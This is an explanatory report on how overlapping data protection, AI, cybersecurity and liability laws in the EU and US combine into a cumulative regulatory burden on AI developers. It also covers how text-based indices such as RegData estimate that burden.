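# Measuring the cumulative burden of overlapping AI rules and its effect on safety work

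## What is cumulative regulatory burden, and why might it matter for safety?

Cumulative regulatory burden is the total effort and cost that all the rules in force impose on one organisation. The term comes from the general study of regulation, where power plants and small businesses are the usual examples. AI developers are a newer example, since they are subject to data protection, product, liability and cybersecurity law as well as AI-specific rules.

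Suppose a company plans to release a new language model in four weeks. Its six-person safety team is testing whether the model can help a user break into a computer network, and how easily a user can talk it out of refusing. In the same four weeks, the team must describe the model, its training data and its known risks to an AI regulator, a data protection authority and a cybersecurity agency, each on a different form. A customer who wants to build the model into a tool for reading medical scans needs a fourth description for the medical device regulator. Most of the facts are the same in all four descriptions, and the people who know those facts are also running the tests.

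AI products can fall under several sets of rules at once. *Smart Regulations, Strong Business* (2026), a report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, gives the example of AI for medical diagnostics, which may fall under medical device rules and also raise data protection concerns. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, has asked the European Commission to let firms' overlapping impact assessments under AI and data rules count for one another.

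### What the burden is, and what it is not

Suppose each of the four files takes one person two weeks, which looks modest to the authority that requires it. Together they take eight of the 24 person-weeks the team has before release. That third of the team's time is the cumulative burden, and it doesn't appear in any of the four separate estimates.

The number of rules doesn't measure their burden, because a count treats a rule that requires a short form the same as one that forbids a release. The OECD acknowledges that the length and number of regulations are an imperfect proxy for burden. The Regulatory Policy Institute disputes the assumption that burden simply rises with the length of the rulebook, since the effect of one set of rules depends on the others.

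A count also depends on what the counter treats as a rule. When the Canadian province of British Columbia inventoried its requirements in 2001, 17 per cent were in statutes, 29 per cent in formal regulations, and 53 per cent in guidance, a category that includes forms and instruction manuals. Jones and McLaughlin (2022), in *Measurement Options for Regulatory Budgeting*, use the inventory to argue that a count of formal regulations misses much of what people have to do. They note that this holds for volume but may not hold for cost. The safety team above might need an hour to read the statute and two weeks to fill in the regulator's template.

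The word "burden" leaves out the benefits of regulation, and the sharpest objection to the concept starts from that omission. Steinzor and Goodwin make it in *Obama Administration's Latest Sop to the Anti-Regulatory Crowd*, written in 2012 for the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation. They use the example of coal-fired power plants, which face many rules because they cause many kinds of harm: they emit greenhouse gases and toxic air pollutants, discharge toxic water, leave toxic ash and harm aquatic life with their water intakes. On this view, a high cumulative burden mostly measures how much damage an industry does.

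That is a good reply to anyone who treats a high total as proof of excess. It is a weaker reply to the worry about the safety team, because a power plant can buy separate equipment for separate pollutants, while the team has the same six people for every file. Even Steinzor and Goodwin, who are firm critics of the concept, accept that some of the load may be waste, such as when an agency could replace two emissions forms with one.

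### Stock, flow and overlap

The stock of regulation is all the rules in force at a given time, and the flow is what lawmakers add or remove over a period. Regulatory accumulation is the growth of the stock as lawmakers add new rules and remove few old ones. In the United States, the number of pages of federal regulation in effect grew from about 10,000 in 1950 to 185,984 in 2019, according to Jones and McLaughlin. The OECD reports that the European Commission made 374 legislative proposals in 1999–2004 and 431 in 2019–2024, a rise of only 15 per cent, but that the average proposal almost doubled in length.

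For an AI developer in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied for about eight years, is part of the stock of existing rules. The limits on AI chatbot interactions in the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in autumn 2026, are part of the flow of new ones. Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that the new proposal arrived before the EU institutions had begun final negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the existing stock. Commissioner Michael McGrath responds that the new proposals close gaps that no current law fully covers. He may well be right, but the proposals would still add to the stock.

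Overlap means that two or more rules, or regulators, cover the same activity of the same organisation. It comes in several kinds, and they call for different remedies:

- Redundancy is overlap in which the rules require the same thing, so that people repeat work. The safety team writes one account of its training data for the AI regulator and rewrites it on the data protection authority's form.
- Inconsistency is overlap in which the rules require different or incompatible things. One rule requires a developer to keep chat logs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident, and another requires it to delete personal data quickly.
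- Some overlap is neither. A security test and a privacy test of the same model look for different faults, and dropping one would leave those faults unfound.

Rules can be inconsistent with each other even when each is carefully drafted and makes sense alone. The OECD describes farmers who must clear vegetation in the dry season to prevent fires but must leave it uncut in the nesting season to protect birds.

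Gross cost is everything a developer spends on meeting a rule, and net cost is gross cost minus what it would have spent without the rule. Suppose a company already pays outside experts to attack its models before release, and a new law requires this testing plus a report to the regulator. Gross cost includes both the experts' fees and the report, but net cost includes only the report. (Regulators also use the term "net benefit", which means benefits minus costs.) Net cost is harder to measure because nobody observes what the company would have done without the rule. It is also more relevant to safety, since a rule with no net cost has added no new work. Such a rule may still matter later, if money is short and the company would otherwise have dropped the testing.

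### Why nobody sees the total

Before adopting a major rule, officials in most rich countries write a regulatory impact assessment, a study of why the rule is needed, what the alternatives are, and what costs and benefits to expect. The method suits a single decision. It compares a world with the new rule to a world without it, so it leaves out the burden of rules already in force. In the invented case, the AI regulator's assessment would record two person-weeks, the data protection authority's another two, and so on. Every estimate could be correct, but no assessment would show the total of eight person-weeks.

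Jones and McLaughlin, who favour capping the volume of regulation, accept that cost-benefit analysis works for individual rules but think extending it to all regulations and guidance would be exceptionally costly. In practice, officials apply it to only a small part of these. The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019) summarises a report by the Council of Economic Advisers, the US president's economic staff. The report found that agencies analyse only the rules they class as "significant", and even for those they rarely consider how one rule affects the cost of another.

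In the EU, the Commission assesses its proposals, and then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, amend them. According to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Parliament used to assess some of its own amendments but no longer does, and the Council has never assessed its own. The published estimate may therefore not match the law that is passed. The Commission has an obvious interest in pointing this out, since the fault lies with the other two institutions.

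Officials could add up the total burden later, when they review existing rules. But the OECD found that only 31 per cent of OECD countries require periodic evaluation of all or major regulations. It attributes part of the wider problem to ministries and regulators writing rules in isolation from each other. Money is another obstacle. When the White House asked agencies in 2012 to consider cumulative effects, *A Confluence of Concerns with the Accumulation of Regulatory Regimens* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) pointed out that an agency on a tight budget can find time for the new analysis only by taking it from another project.

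That White House request shows how weak the duty has been. Sunstein wrote *Cumulative Effects of Regulations* (2012) as head of the office that reviews federal regulations. The memorandum asked agencies to consider sensible steps "where appropriate and feasible", such as consulting companies early and coordinating the timing of rules for one industry. It gave no method for calculating the total burden.

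The closest European attempt to measure the cumulative burden of digital rules is the Commission's Digital Fitness Check. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation in inquiry on Digital Fitness Check* (2026) records that the call for evidence sought views on the rules' cumulative impact on people, businesses and authorities. The call closed on 11 March 2026 with just under 200 submissions, and IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, noted that the check's scope and the tools the Commission would propose were still unclear. The Commission's public summary of its digital simplification work, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement* (4 November 2026), promised more "regulatory deep cleaning" but reported no results from the check.

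### Two questions

AI rules burden developers in such different ways that a single scale may not be able to measure them all. A reporting deadline takes staff time. A ban on using certain data prevents developers from building what they could have made with it, and a liability rule may cost little until somebody is hurt. Researchers have tried counting binding words in legal texts, adding up staff time, and totaling financial costs, and each method works better for some kinds of rules than for others.

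The behaviour question is whether a higher total burden changes safety-relevant behaviour, and in which direction. Safety-relevant behaviour is what a developer does that changes the chance or size of harm: testing, fixing, securing or monitoring a system, or delaying or withholding it. Box-checking compliance, by contrast, satisfies the form of a rule, usually by producing a document, without lowering the risk the rule is about.

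Box-checking also happens inside governments. Nearly all OECD members have adopted practices such as impact assessment to improve their decisions. The OECD finds that officials tend to carry out these assessments late, and that in about half of them the cost-benefit analysis covers only the option the government already prefers, so the document gets written after the choice is made. The causes it names include time constraints and competing priorities, which the six people on the safety team would recognise. However, this evidence is about officials and doesn't show that engineers behave the same way.

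Even an exact measure of the cumulative burden would not show how it affects safety work, because a total of hours or dollars does not distinguish a day spent red-teaming a model from a day spent filling out a fourth compliance form.

One of two rival expectations about behaviour is that accumulated rules crowd out safety work. The 2019 article in The Regulatory Review describes three ways, which it credits to Carew, in which accumulated rules could be more burdensome than they appear. The buildup may block growth and innovation, rules may conflict or duplicate one another with unintended results, and managers may move time and money from innovation to compliance. The third is the one that bears on safety, but only if the hours come from testing and fixing rather than from product development or new hires. They do in the invented case, because only the testers know the facts, but they might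 not at a company with a separate compliance staff.

The other expectation is that rules create safety work that would not otherwise exist. A developer racing to release has reasons to cut testing short, and a legal duty gives the safety team a budget and an argument for delay. If the rules address different harms, more rules should lead developers to find more faults. Some support comes from businesses, even though they pay to comply. In the OECD's 2025 survey, business organisations in 73 per cent of countries saw regulation as bad for innovation, but those in only 17 per cent saw it as bad for preventing systemic risks. These opinions concern regulation across whole economies, so they are only weak evidence about AI in particular.

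Rules can both prompt safety work and crowd it out at the same company. The first rule may lead a developer to run a test, and the fifth may then leave fewer resources for it. A researcher would have to compare how many tests the developer ran, what it fixed and what it held back, with the rules and without them, because hours of paperwork alone would not show which effect is larger.

### Who does the counting

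In The Regulatory Review's *Improving How We Measure Cumulative Regulatory Impact*, the regulation scholar Stuart Shapiro complains that most people who have tried to measure the total burden of regulation either say openly that it is too high or work for institutions that hold that view. He thinks some of the resulting criticism is deserved, but that critics too often become hostile to measuring the burden at all.

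The best-known numbers come from the free-market institutes. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Accumulation and Its Costs* reports that US output in 2012 was $4 trillion lower than it would have been if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. Patrick McLaughlin co-wrote both the study behind that figure and the paper with Jones that recommends regulatory budgets. The measure, the finding and the remedy therefore come from a small group of people, though this does not make the estimate wrong. The figure also covers only lost output and does not count the injuries that the rules prevented.

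Companies and industry groups have first-hand experience of the regulatory burden and a direct interest in reducing it. *The Cumulative Regulatory Burden*, published by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, acknowledges that the burden is difficult to quantify. Meta (2026), which develops AI models, was less cautious in its submission to the Digital Fitness Check. It called the evidence "unequivocal" that regulation is a primary cause of Europe's digital decline, and cited the fall in Europe's share of the sector's global market value from 30 per cent in 2000 to 7 per cent. That figure shows the decline but does not separate the effect of regulation from that of other causes.

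Advocates of regulation have the opposite interest, and Steinzor and Goodwin argue from principle without estimating total benefits. Academic economists' work is peer reviewed, but they tend to study what is in their data, which is more often growth and employment than avoided accidents. Safety scientists study behaviour in hazardous industries more directly, but usually at only a few sites. Public audit offices can see how agencies duplicate each other's work but have less access to what happens inside companies.

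Even the OECD's surveys require careful interpretation. Business organisations in 78 per cent of countries said that rules were badly matched to risks or goals, but in nearly every country only one organisation responded. Only 26 per cent of government respondents shared the concern. The gap could mean that officials underestimate the burden, or that businesses give too little weight to what the rules protect, and an opinion survey cannot show which explanation is right.

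Shapiro wants more people to count rules because bad numbers otherwise go unchallenged. Such counts don't necessarily favour deregulation. By counting rules, Shapiro, Cary Coglianese and Natasha Sarin found that the Trump administration had done very little to reduce regulation overall, despite its claims.

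## Which rules apply to an AI developer at the same time?

The rules that bind an AI developer depend on what it does. Handling personal data triggers one law, selling an app triggers another, and training a very large model triggers several more. A startup that adapts someone else's model for accountants may face only two or three of these laws. Most of them apply to a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models and meets the thresholds that state or EU law sets for special duties.

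Suppose such a company trains its models in California, runs a chatbot with subscribers in Europe and the United States, and sells a downloadable app. The table lists the main laws that apply to it as of early December 2026.

| Law | What triggers it | Who enforces it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Processing the personal data of people in the EU | National data protection authorities | Since May 2018 |
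| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | Placing such a model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | Supplying or using AI for listed sensitive purposes or in regulated products | National authorities, in some cases the AI Office | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
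| Data Act (EU) | Making connected products or running cloud services | National authorities | Since September 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Selling devices or software that connect to a network | National market surveillance authorities | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | A defective product, including software, that causes harm | Injured people, in national courts | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
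| SB 53 (California) | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | State attorney general | Since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Being a large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million | State attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Being a large frontier developer | State authorities | From the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
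| Privacy regulations (California) | Handling Californians' personal data above certain business thresholds | State privacy agency and attorney general | In phases from January 2026 |
| Consumer protection and tort law (US) | Deceiving or unfairly harming consumers, or injuring somebody | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general, injured people | Long in force |

### What the European laws require

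The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, including AI training. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, identifies "legitimate interests" as the usual basis for AI. A company relying on this basis must show that its reasons for using the data outweigh the interests of the people the data describes. It must also keep records, secure the data, assess risky processing in advance, and respond to people who ask to see, correct or delete their data.

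The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

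The high-risk rules are longer, covering risk management, dataset quality, automatic logs, human oversight and a formal conformity assessment before sale. None of them applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its preamble gives late technical standards and slow national preparations as the reason, and says they made the burden "heavier than expected".

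Other parts of the AI Act are already in force. Bans on practices such as social scoring began in February 2025. On 2 December 2026 the European Union added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans also cover general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Older systems that generate text, images or sound had until the same day to start marking their output as artificial. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, points out that other transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, were not deferred.

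The Data Act has little effect on a company that only trains models. It gives users of connected products the right to obtain the data those products generate, so the manufacturer of an AI-equipped farm machine must let the farmer take the sensor data elsewhere. It also requires cloud providers to help customers switch providers. Graux and colleagues conclude that model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, generally fall outside these rights, with a possible exception for some cloud customers.

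The Cyber Resilience Act would apply to the company because of its app. The company must already report security holes that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027 it must also assess the app's security risks, document them and supply updates.

The Product Liability Directive requires EU countries to let people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless, and it now counts software and AI as products. The directive involves no form or filing, but a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. An injured person could therefore use a company's failure to meet a duty under another EU law as evidence years later.

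### What the American laws require

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* puts the law's threshold for such a risk at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Frontier developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and the large ones must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary company commitments into public accountability. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so much of what it requires depends on what each company writes in its framework.

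New York's RAISE Act also requires published safety frameworks. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits. From 2028, large developers must pay for one every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in a July 2026 alert.

State privacy law has a much lower threshold. About twenty states have general privacy statutes, and California's regulations go furthest on AI. From January 2027, a business that uses automated tools for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must tell people in advance, explain the tool and usually let them opt out. Most of these duties fall on the developer's customers. But a developer that trains such a tool on personal data must assess the privacy risks itself and give customers the facts they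 need for their own assessments.

Colorado is harder to classify. Its legislature passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, with duties for both developers and users of systems that make consequential decisions. In 2025 it postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Whether to count the law, and in which version, depends on what binds companies on the day of the count.

The oldest American rules that apply to AI developers don't mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar statutes. A company that publishes a safety framework and ignores it could face a deception claim as well as a penalty under SB 53. Tort law lets people sue if they are injured by careless conduct or a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot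 to proceed after the death of a teenager who had used it. These laws generate almost no routine paperwork, so a count of forms would leave them out, even though a company's lawyers would take them into account.

### Where the duties meet

#### Risk assessment

The hypothetical company could have to carry out five kinds of risk assessment. The GDPR requires one for risky data processing, and California's privacy regulations require a similar one. The AI Act requires an assessment of systemic risk, and the state frontier laws require an assessment of catastrophic risk. The Cyber Resilience Act will require one for the app's security.

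Most of the redundancy is within two pairs of rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, lists risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. SB 53 covers much the same risks, so the same tests could provide evidence for both. The two privacy assessments also share most of their facts. A privacy assessment and a weapons assessment share little beyond the description of the model.

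The AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which people often cite when they complain about duplication. The duty falls on certain organisations that use high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, and not normally on the developer. It won't begin until December 2027, and these organisations will be able to refer to their GDPR assessment for the parts that match.

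#### Technical documentation

Documentation duties have different audiences. Under the AI Act, the company keeps a detailed file for the AI Office and a second one for businesses that build on the model, while SB 53 requires a public report. Two other duties are redundant, because another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, and the AI Act also requires a public summary of training content, on the EU's own template.

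Graux and colleagues also find overlap in the record-keeping rules. The GDPR requires records of data processing, while the AI Act will require automatic logs and technical files for high-risk systems. Both requirements are meant to let an authority reconstruct what happened, and companies may end up keeping two similar sets of records.

#### Incident reporting

The deadlines for reporting incidents are the easiest duties to compare.

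| Law | What the company must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited security hole or severe security incident in a product | 24 hours, with more detail at 72 hours |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
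| AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest disruptions |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The table overstates the burden in most cases, because the laws define an incident differently. Suppose attackers steal the company's model weights along with a database of European users' chats, and nobody is hurt. The company would have 72 hours to report the stolen chats under the GDPR and five days to report the stolen weights under the code of practice. It wouldn't have to report the theft under SB 53, which counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. The company's staff would still have to work out which definitions the event meets, probably while trying to shut the attackers out.

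Graux and colleagues examine another overlap, between the AI Act, the GDPR and the NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law for important services such as energy, health and cloud computing. An organisation covered by NIS2 that supplies or uses high-risk AI might have to report one event under all three laws, to different authorities on different timetables. They also see a possible advantage in this, because the cybersecurity team receives a quick warning and the AI regulator receives a fuller account later. The second report is wasteful only if the first recipient would have passed the information on.

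#### Audit

Audits required under different rules overlap less than their shared name implies. The Illinois audit covers how a developer handles severe risks from its models. California's privacy regulations phase in audits of how well companies protect personal data, starting with the largest businesses in 2028. The AI Act will require an outside assessment of some high-risk systems before they are sold. A developer could face all of these within about a year, and one auditor would rarely have the skills to do more than one of them.

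#### Cybersecurity

A developer may have to meet several security standards on the same computers. The GDPR requires "appropriate" protection for personal data. The AI Act requires protection for systemic-risk models and will later require high-risk systems to have defences against AI-specific attacks, such as poisoned training data. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights.

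In practice, good access controls serve all of these. But the GDPR's standard varies with the context and the AI Act's is more technical, so Graux and colleagues point out that a company can't be sure that meeting one will satisfy the authority behind the other. EU lawmakers did resolve this kind of uncertainty for some products, by treating high-risk AI that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rules.

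### Overlap and conflict in the Parliament's study

The study by Graux and colleagues is the most detailed account of how European rules overlap. The European Parliament's industry committee requested it, with the stated aim of a competitive European AI industry. The study relies on legal analysis and a literature review, so it can show where duties overlap but not how many hours they take. It does not cover liability law.

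Its annex compares the AI Act with nine other laws or legal frameworks in 28 rows. Seventeen rows are overlaps, six are gaps that neither law settles, and two are a mixture. Only three are inconsistencies, all involving the GDPR.

- The AI Act expects developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, which may require sensitive data about health or ethnicity. The GDPR forbids the use of such data outside narrow exceptions.
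- Breaking the AI Act weakens a company's claim to a "legitimate interest" under the GDPR.
- The GDPR coordinates cross-border cases through a lead authority, while the AI Act divides supervision between national authorities and the AI Office. The same conduct could therefore lead to parallel investigations and different remedies.

The bias problem was the clearest conflict of the three, and the European Union has since addressed it. The July 2026 regulation gives developers a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, and extends it beyond high-risk systems. The point about legitimate interests is hardly a conflict, since a company that obeys the AI Act can satisfy both laws. Supervision is still split. The AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but data protection authorities keep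 their own powers over the same companies.

One row marked as a gap looks more like a conflict than two of the three inconsistencies do. A person can demand that a company delete their data, but the data may have been absorbed into a model's weights, or may be in logs that the AI Act requires the company to keep. Graux and colleagues write that companies remain bound to honour requests they "cannot technically fulfil". They class this as a problem of implementation because the right itself is clear, but that distinction may not help an engineer who is asked to delete a file the company is required to keep.

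In the study's tables, duplication is common but outright contradiction is rare. This supports a narrower complaint than the summary's warning of "duplicative, inconsistent or unclear requirements". Many of the overlaps also involve duties for high-risk systems that won't apply for at least a year. The GDPR could change before then. The Digital Omnibus would amend it along with the Data Act and NIS2, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* noted that those amendments were still under negotiation.

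### Bills, laws and federal pre-emption

Widely quoted counts of American AI rules often mix proposed bills with enacted laws. When the White House presented an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, it cited more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislatures had introduced. Bills impose no legal duties, though a company may pay people to track them. A count of enacted laws is more useful. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, as cited by the technology news site Built In, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025. Even that count is a poor measure of a frontier developer's obligations, because state AI laws also cover matters such as election deepfakes and the government's own use of AI.

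CCIA (2026), the American parent of the trade association that lobbies in Brussels, reports that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 introduced AI legislation, and warns of "increasingly fragmented requirements". The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, looked only at state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 and found a growing consensus instead of a patchwork. The two organisations want different things from Congress, but they also looked at different material, and proposed bills vary more than enacted laws.

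The frontier laws fit fairly well with the view that a consensus is forming. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment compared bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that all three would require major developers to publish safety protocols. The California and New York bills became law, but Michigan's has not. CSIS, another Washington think tank, also describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework*. A developer could probably write one framework and adapt it for California, New York and Illinois. A single incident procedure would have to meet the shortest deadline.

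Congress has not pre-empted state laws on frontier AI, which would mean displacing them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. The December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported on 4 December 2026 that Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law or would override stronger state rules.

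If Congress does act, federal rules could replace some state duties without a dispute. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three frontier laws let state officials accept equivalent federal rules in place of certain state ones. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. Until such federal rules exist, a large frontier developer must meet California's requirements now and those of New York and Illinois from January.

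## How is burden measured from the text of rules?

The rules that bind an AI developer are public, but the developer's spending of time and money on compliance mostly isn't, so many researchers measure burden from the text of the rules. A text-based burden index is a number computed from the wording of rules and used to estimate how heavily they weigh on an industry or firm. The best-known indices cover US federal regulation, which the government collects in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Code has 50 titles, each covering a broad subject, and each title is divided into parts that each cover a single programme or function.

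### Pages

The crudest measure is a page count. The economists Dawson and Seater measured federal regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations each year, as Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin explain in *RegData* (2014).

Other researchers have counted pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, where agencies publish new and proposed rules, but this is a worse guide to burden. A new rule in the Register comes with pages of explanation and economic analysis that have no legal force, and some issues have contained hundreds of blank pages. Repeals also take up space, so deregulation makes the Register longer even though it can make the Code shorter.

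Even in the Code, one page may impose a heavy burden and the next almost none. Page counts also depend on layout, because the title on wildlife and fisheries has many maps and tables, and formatting guidelines can change over time. Counting words avoids the layout problem but still doesn't measure how much each rule matters. Neither count shows who bears the burden, because a total for the whole Code is the same for a bank and a sheep farm.

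Researchers still use page counts. In *Measuring the volume of EU financial regulation*, Wright, Bierbaum and Thornhill (2025) estimate that the EU's financial rulebook has 1,629 documents and roughly 95,500 pages. They work for New Financial, a think tank that depends on industry funding. ESMT Berlin's *Germany's regulatory reckoning* reports that a "bureaucracy index" based on the volume of German federal legislation rose by around 60 per cent between 2010 and 2024.

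### Binding words

RegData is the most widely used attempt to do better. Omar Al-Ubaydli and Patrick McLaughlin launched it in 2012 with the free-market Mercatus Center. Their program counts each occurrence in the Code of the strings "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited" as one restriction. The idea is that regulation works mainly by changing what people can legally do, and that drafters use a fairly standard set of words to set limits. By this count, the Code grew from 830,000 restrictions in 1997 to about a million in 2012.

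The program would count three restrictions in this invented rule: "A developer must test each model before release. It must keep the results for five years. A developer with fewer than ten employees is not required to keep the results." It finds "must" twice, each time in a duty, and "required" once, in an exemption. If lawmakers deleted the last sentence, small developers would also have to keep the results, but the count would fall to two.

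Lists cause the opposite error. If a rule says a company "must submit the following" and then lists ten documents, the original program counts only one restriction. Since version 4.0, RegData has also offered a count that includes list items. McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *RegData U.S. 5.0 User's Guide*, expect most researchers to prefer this count.

It isn't obvious that counting restrictions improves on counting words. In the original data, the correlation between the two counts was between 0.93 and 0.96, depending on the size of the unit of text. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin say it is an "open empirical question" whether restrictions are the better measure.

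### From the whole Code to one industry

RegData's more original contribution is to divide the restrictions among industries. No part of the Code corresponds neatly to one industry. A shipowner, for example, has to look at the titles on shipping, navigable waters and transportation. RegData therefore scores each part's relevance to each industry on the standard North American list.

The first version based relevance on words from the industries' names. A part that often mentioned "insurer" scored highly for finance and insurance. This worked badly for some names. The word "information" appears throughout the Code, mostly unconnected to the information industry, while "credit intermediation", the official name for an industry that consists mainly of banks, hardly appears. Of the 89 mid-sized industries that the program could handle, 11 had no usable matches. These were recorded as missing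 data because it would have been absurd to call them unregulated.

RegData has used machine learning since version 2.1, according to QuantGov's *The History of RegData*. Researchers train a classifier on documents whose industries they already know. Many of these are Federal Register rules in which the agency named the affected industries, and others come from sources such as Wikipedia. The classifier learns which language goes with which industry, then estimates the probability that each part of the Code is relevant to each industry. Older classifiers used only word frequencies. Version 5.0 uses RoBERTa, a language model that also accounts for word order. It first picks a broad sector, then chooses among the industries within it.

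The last step is a weighted sum. For each part, the researcher multiplies the number of restrictions by the part's relevance to the industry, and then adds up the results:

Industry score = sum over all parts of (relevance of the part × restrictions in the part)

Suppose a rulebook has only three parts and a researcher wants the score for software companies. All the numbers here are invented.

| Part | Restrictions | Relevance to software | Product |
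|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer data | 200 | 0.9 | 180 |
| Workplace safety | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Export of computer code | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| **Total** | | | **310** |

The score is 310. Almost a third of it comes from workplace safety rules that barely concern the industry, because a small probability multiplied by a long text still gives a large number. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin describe a variant that counts only the parts whose relevance is above a threshold, and counts those in full. With a threshold of 0.5, the score would be 250. Under either method, the export rules contribute little, even if one of their 50 restrictions bans the industry from selling its main product abroad.

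The relevance scores are fairly rough. When McLaughlin and colleagues tested the version 5.0 classifier on documents it had not seen in training, it found on average only half of the correct industry labels, and about two thirds of the labels it assigned were correct. Its overall accuracy was 98.9 per cent, but the guide warns that such figures can be inflated. Most industries are irrelevant to any given document, so a classifier that marked every industry as irrelevant would still be right nearly all the time. RegData multiplies by a probability instead of a yes or no, so these errors don't pass directly into the totals. But the guide also tells researchers not to mix the new industry data with older editions, because the change of classifier altered the results significantly, which means an industry's measured burden can change even when no rule has.

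### Does the count track the burden?

Nobody can observe the "true" amount of regulation, so Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin tested their index indirectly. They looked at periods when experts agree that an industry became more or less regulated, and checked whether the index moved in the same direction. They acknowledge that the test is easy to pass when regulation increased, because nearly every measure of regulation rises over time. Any rising series would pass, including the number of computers in an industry. A harder test is whether the index falls when an industry is known to have been deregulated, but the most prominent deregulations in the United States happened before 1997, when the original data began.

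They also compared their industry scores with an existing measure for a single period. They decided against a third kind of test, whether the index predicts something that regulation is known to affect, because there was no agreed result to check against. Economists who see regulation as a remedy for market failure predict different effects on almost any outcome from those who see it as a favour to incumbents.

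A researcher who looks only at RegData's totals can mistake a change in where rules are written for deregulation. In 2022 the total fell by 5,606 restrictions, which surprised McLaughlin and colleagues because annual falls are so rare. They traced most of the fall to two actions by the Environmental Protection Agency, which had moved requirements out of the Code and into outside documents that the Code incorporates by reference. Companies still had to follow those documents, but RegData doesn't count the restrictions in them. About 6.4 per cent of the Code's parts cite material of this kind.

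The most recent figures, in *Regulatory Crosswinds* (McLaughlin, 2026), show that the number of restrictions fell by 9,751, or 0.87 per cent, in the first year of Donald Trump's second presidency. The number of words fell by 0.57 per cent. These are small changes for a government that made deregulation a priority. The government may have removed few rules, or it may have removed a few very costly ones, and we can't tell which from the count.

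Charles Calomiris, Harry Mamaysky and Ruoke Yang press this objection in a brief for the Cato Institute, which also favours less regulation. They point out that in the first year of Trump's first presidency, the volume of regulatory text grew at the same rate as in an average year under Barack Obama, while the number of new rules with high estimated costs fell steeply. They argue that the growth rate held steady because a fixed number of officials will write roughly the same number of words a year, whether or not the words matter.

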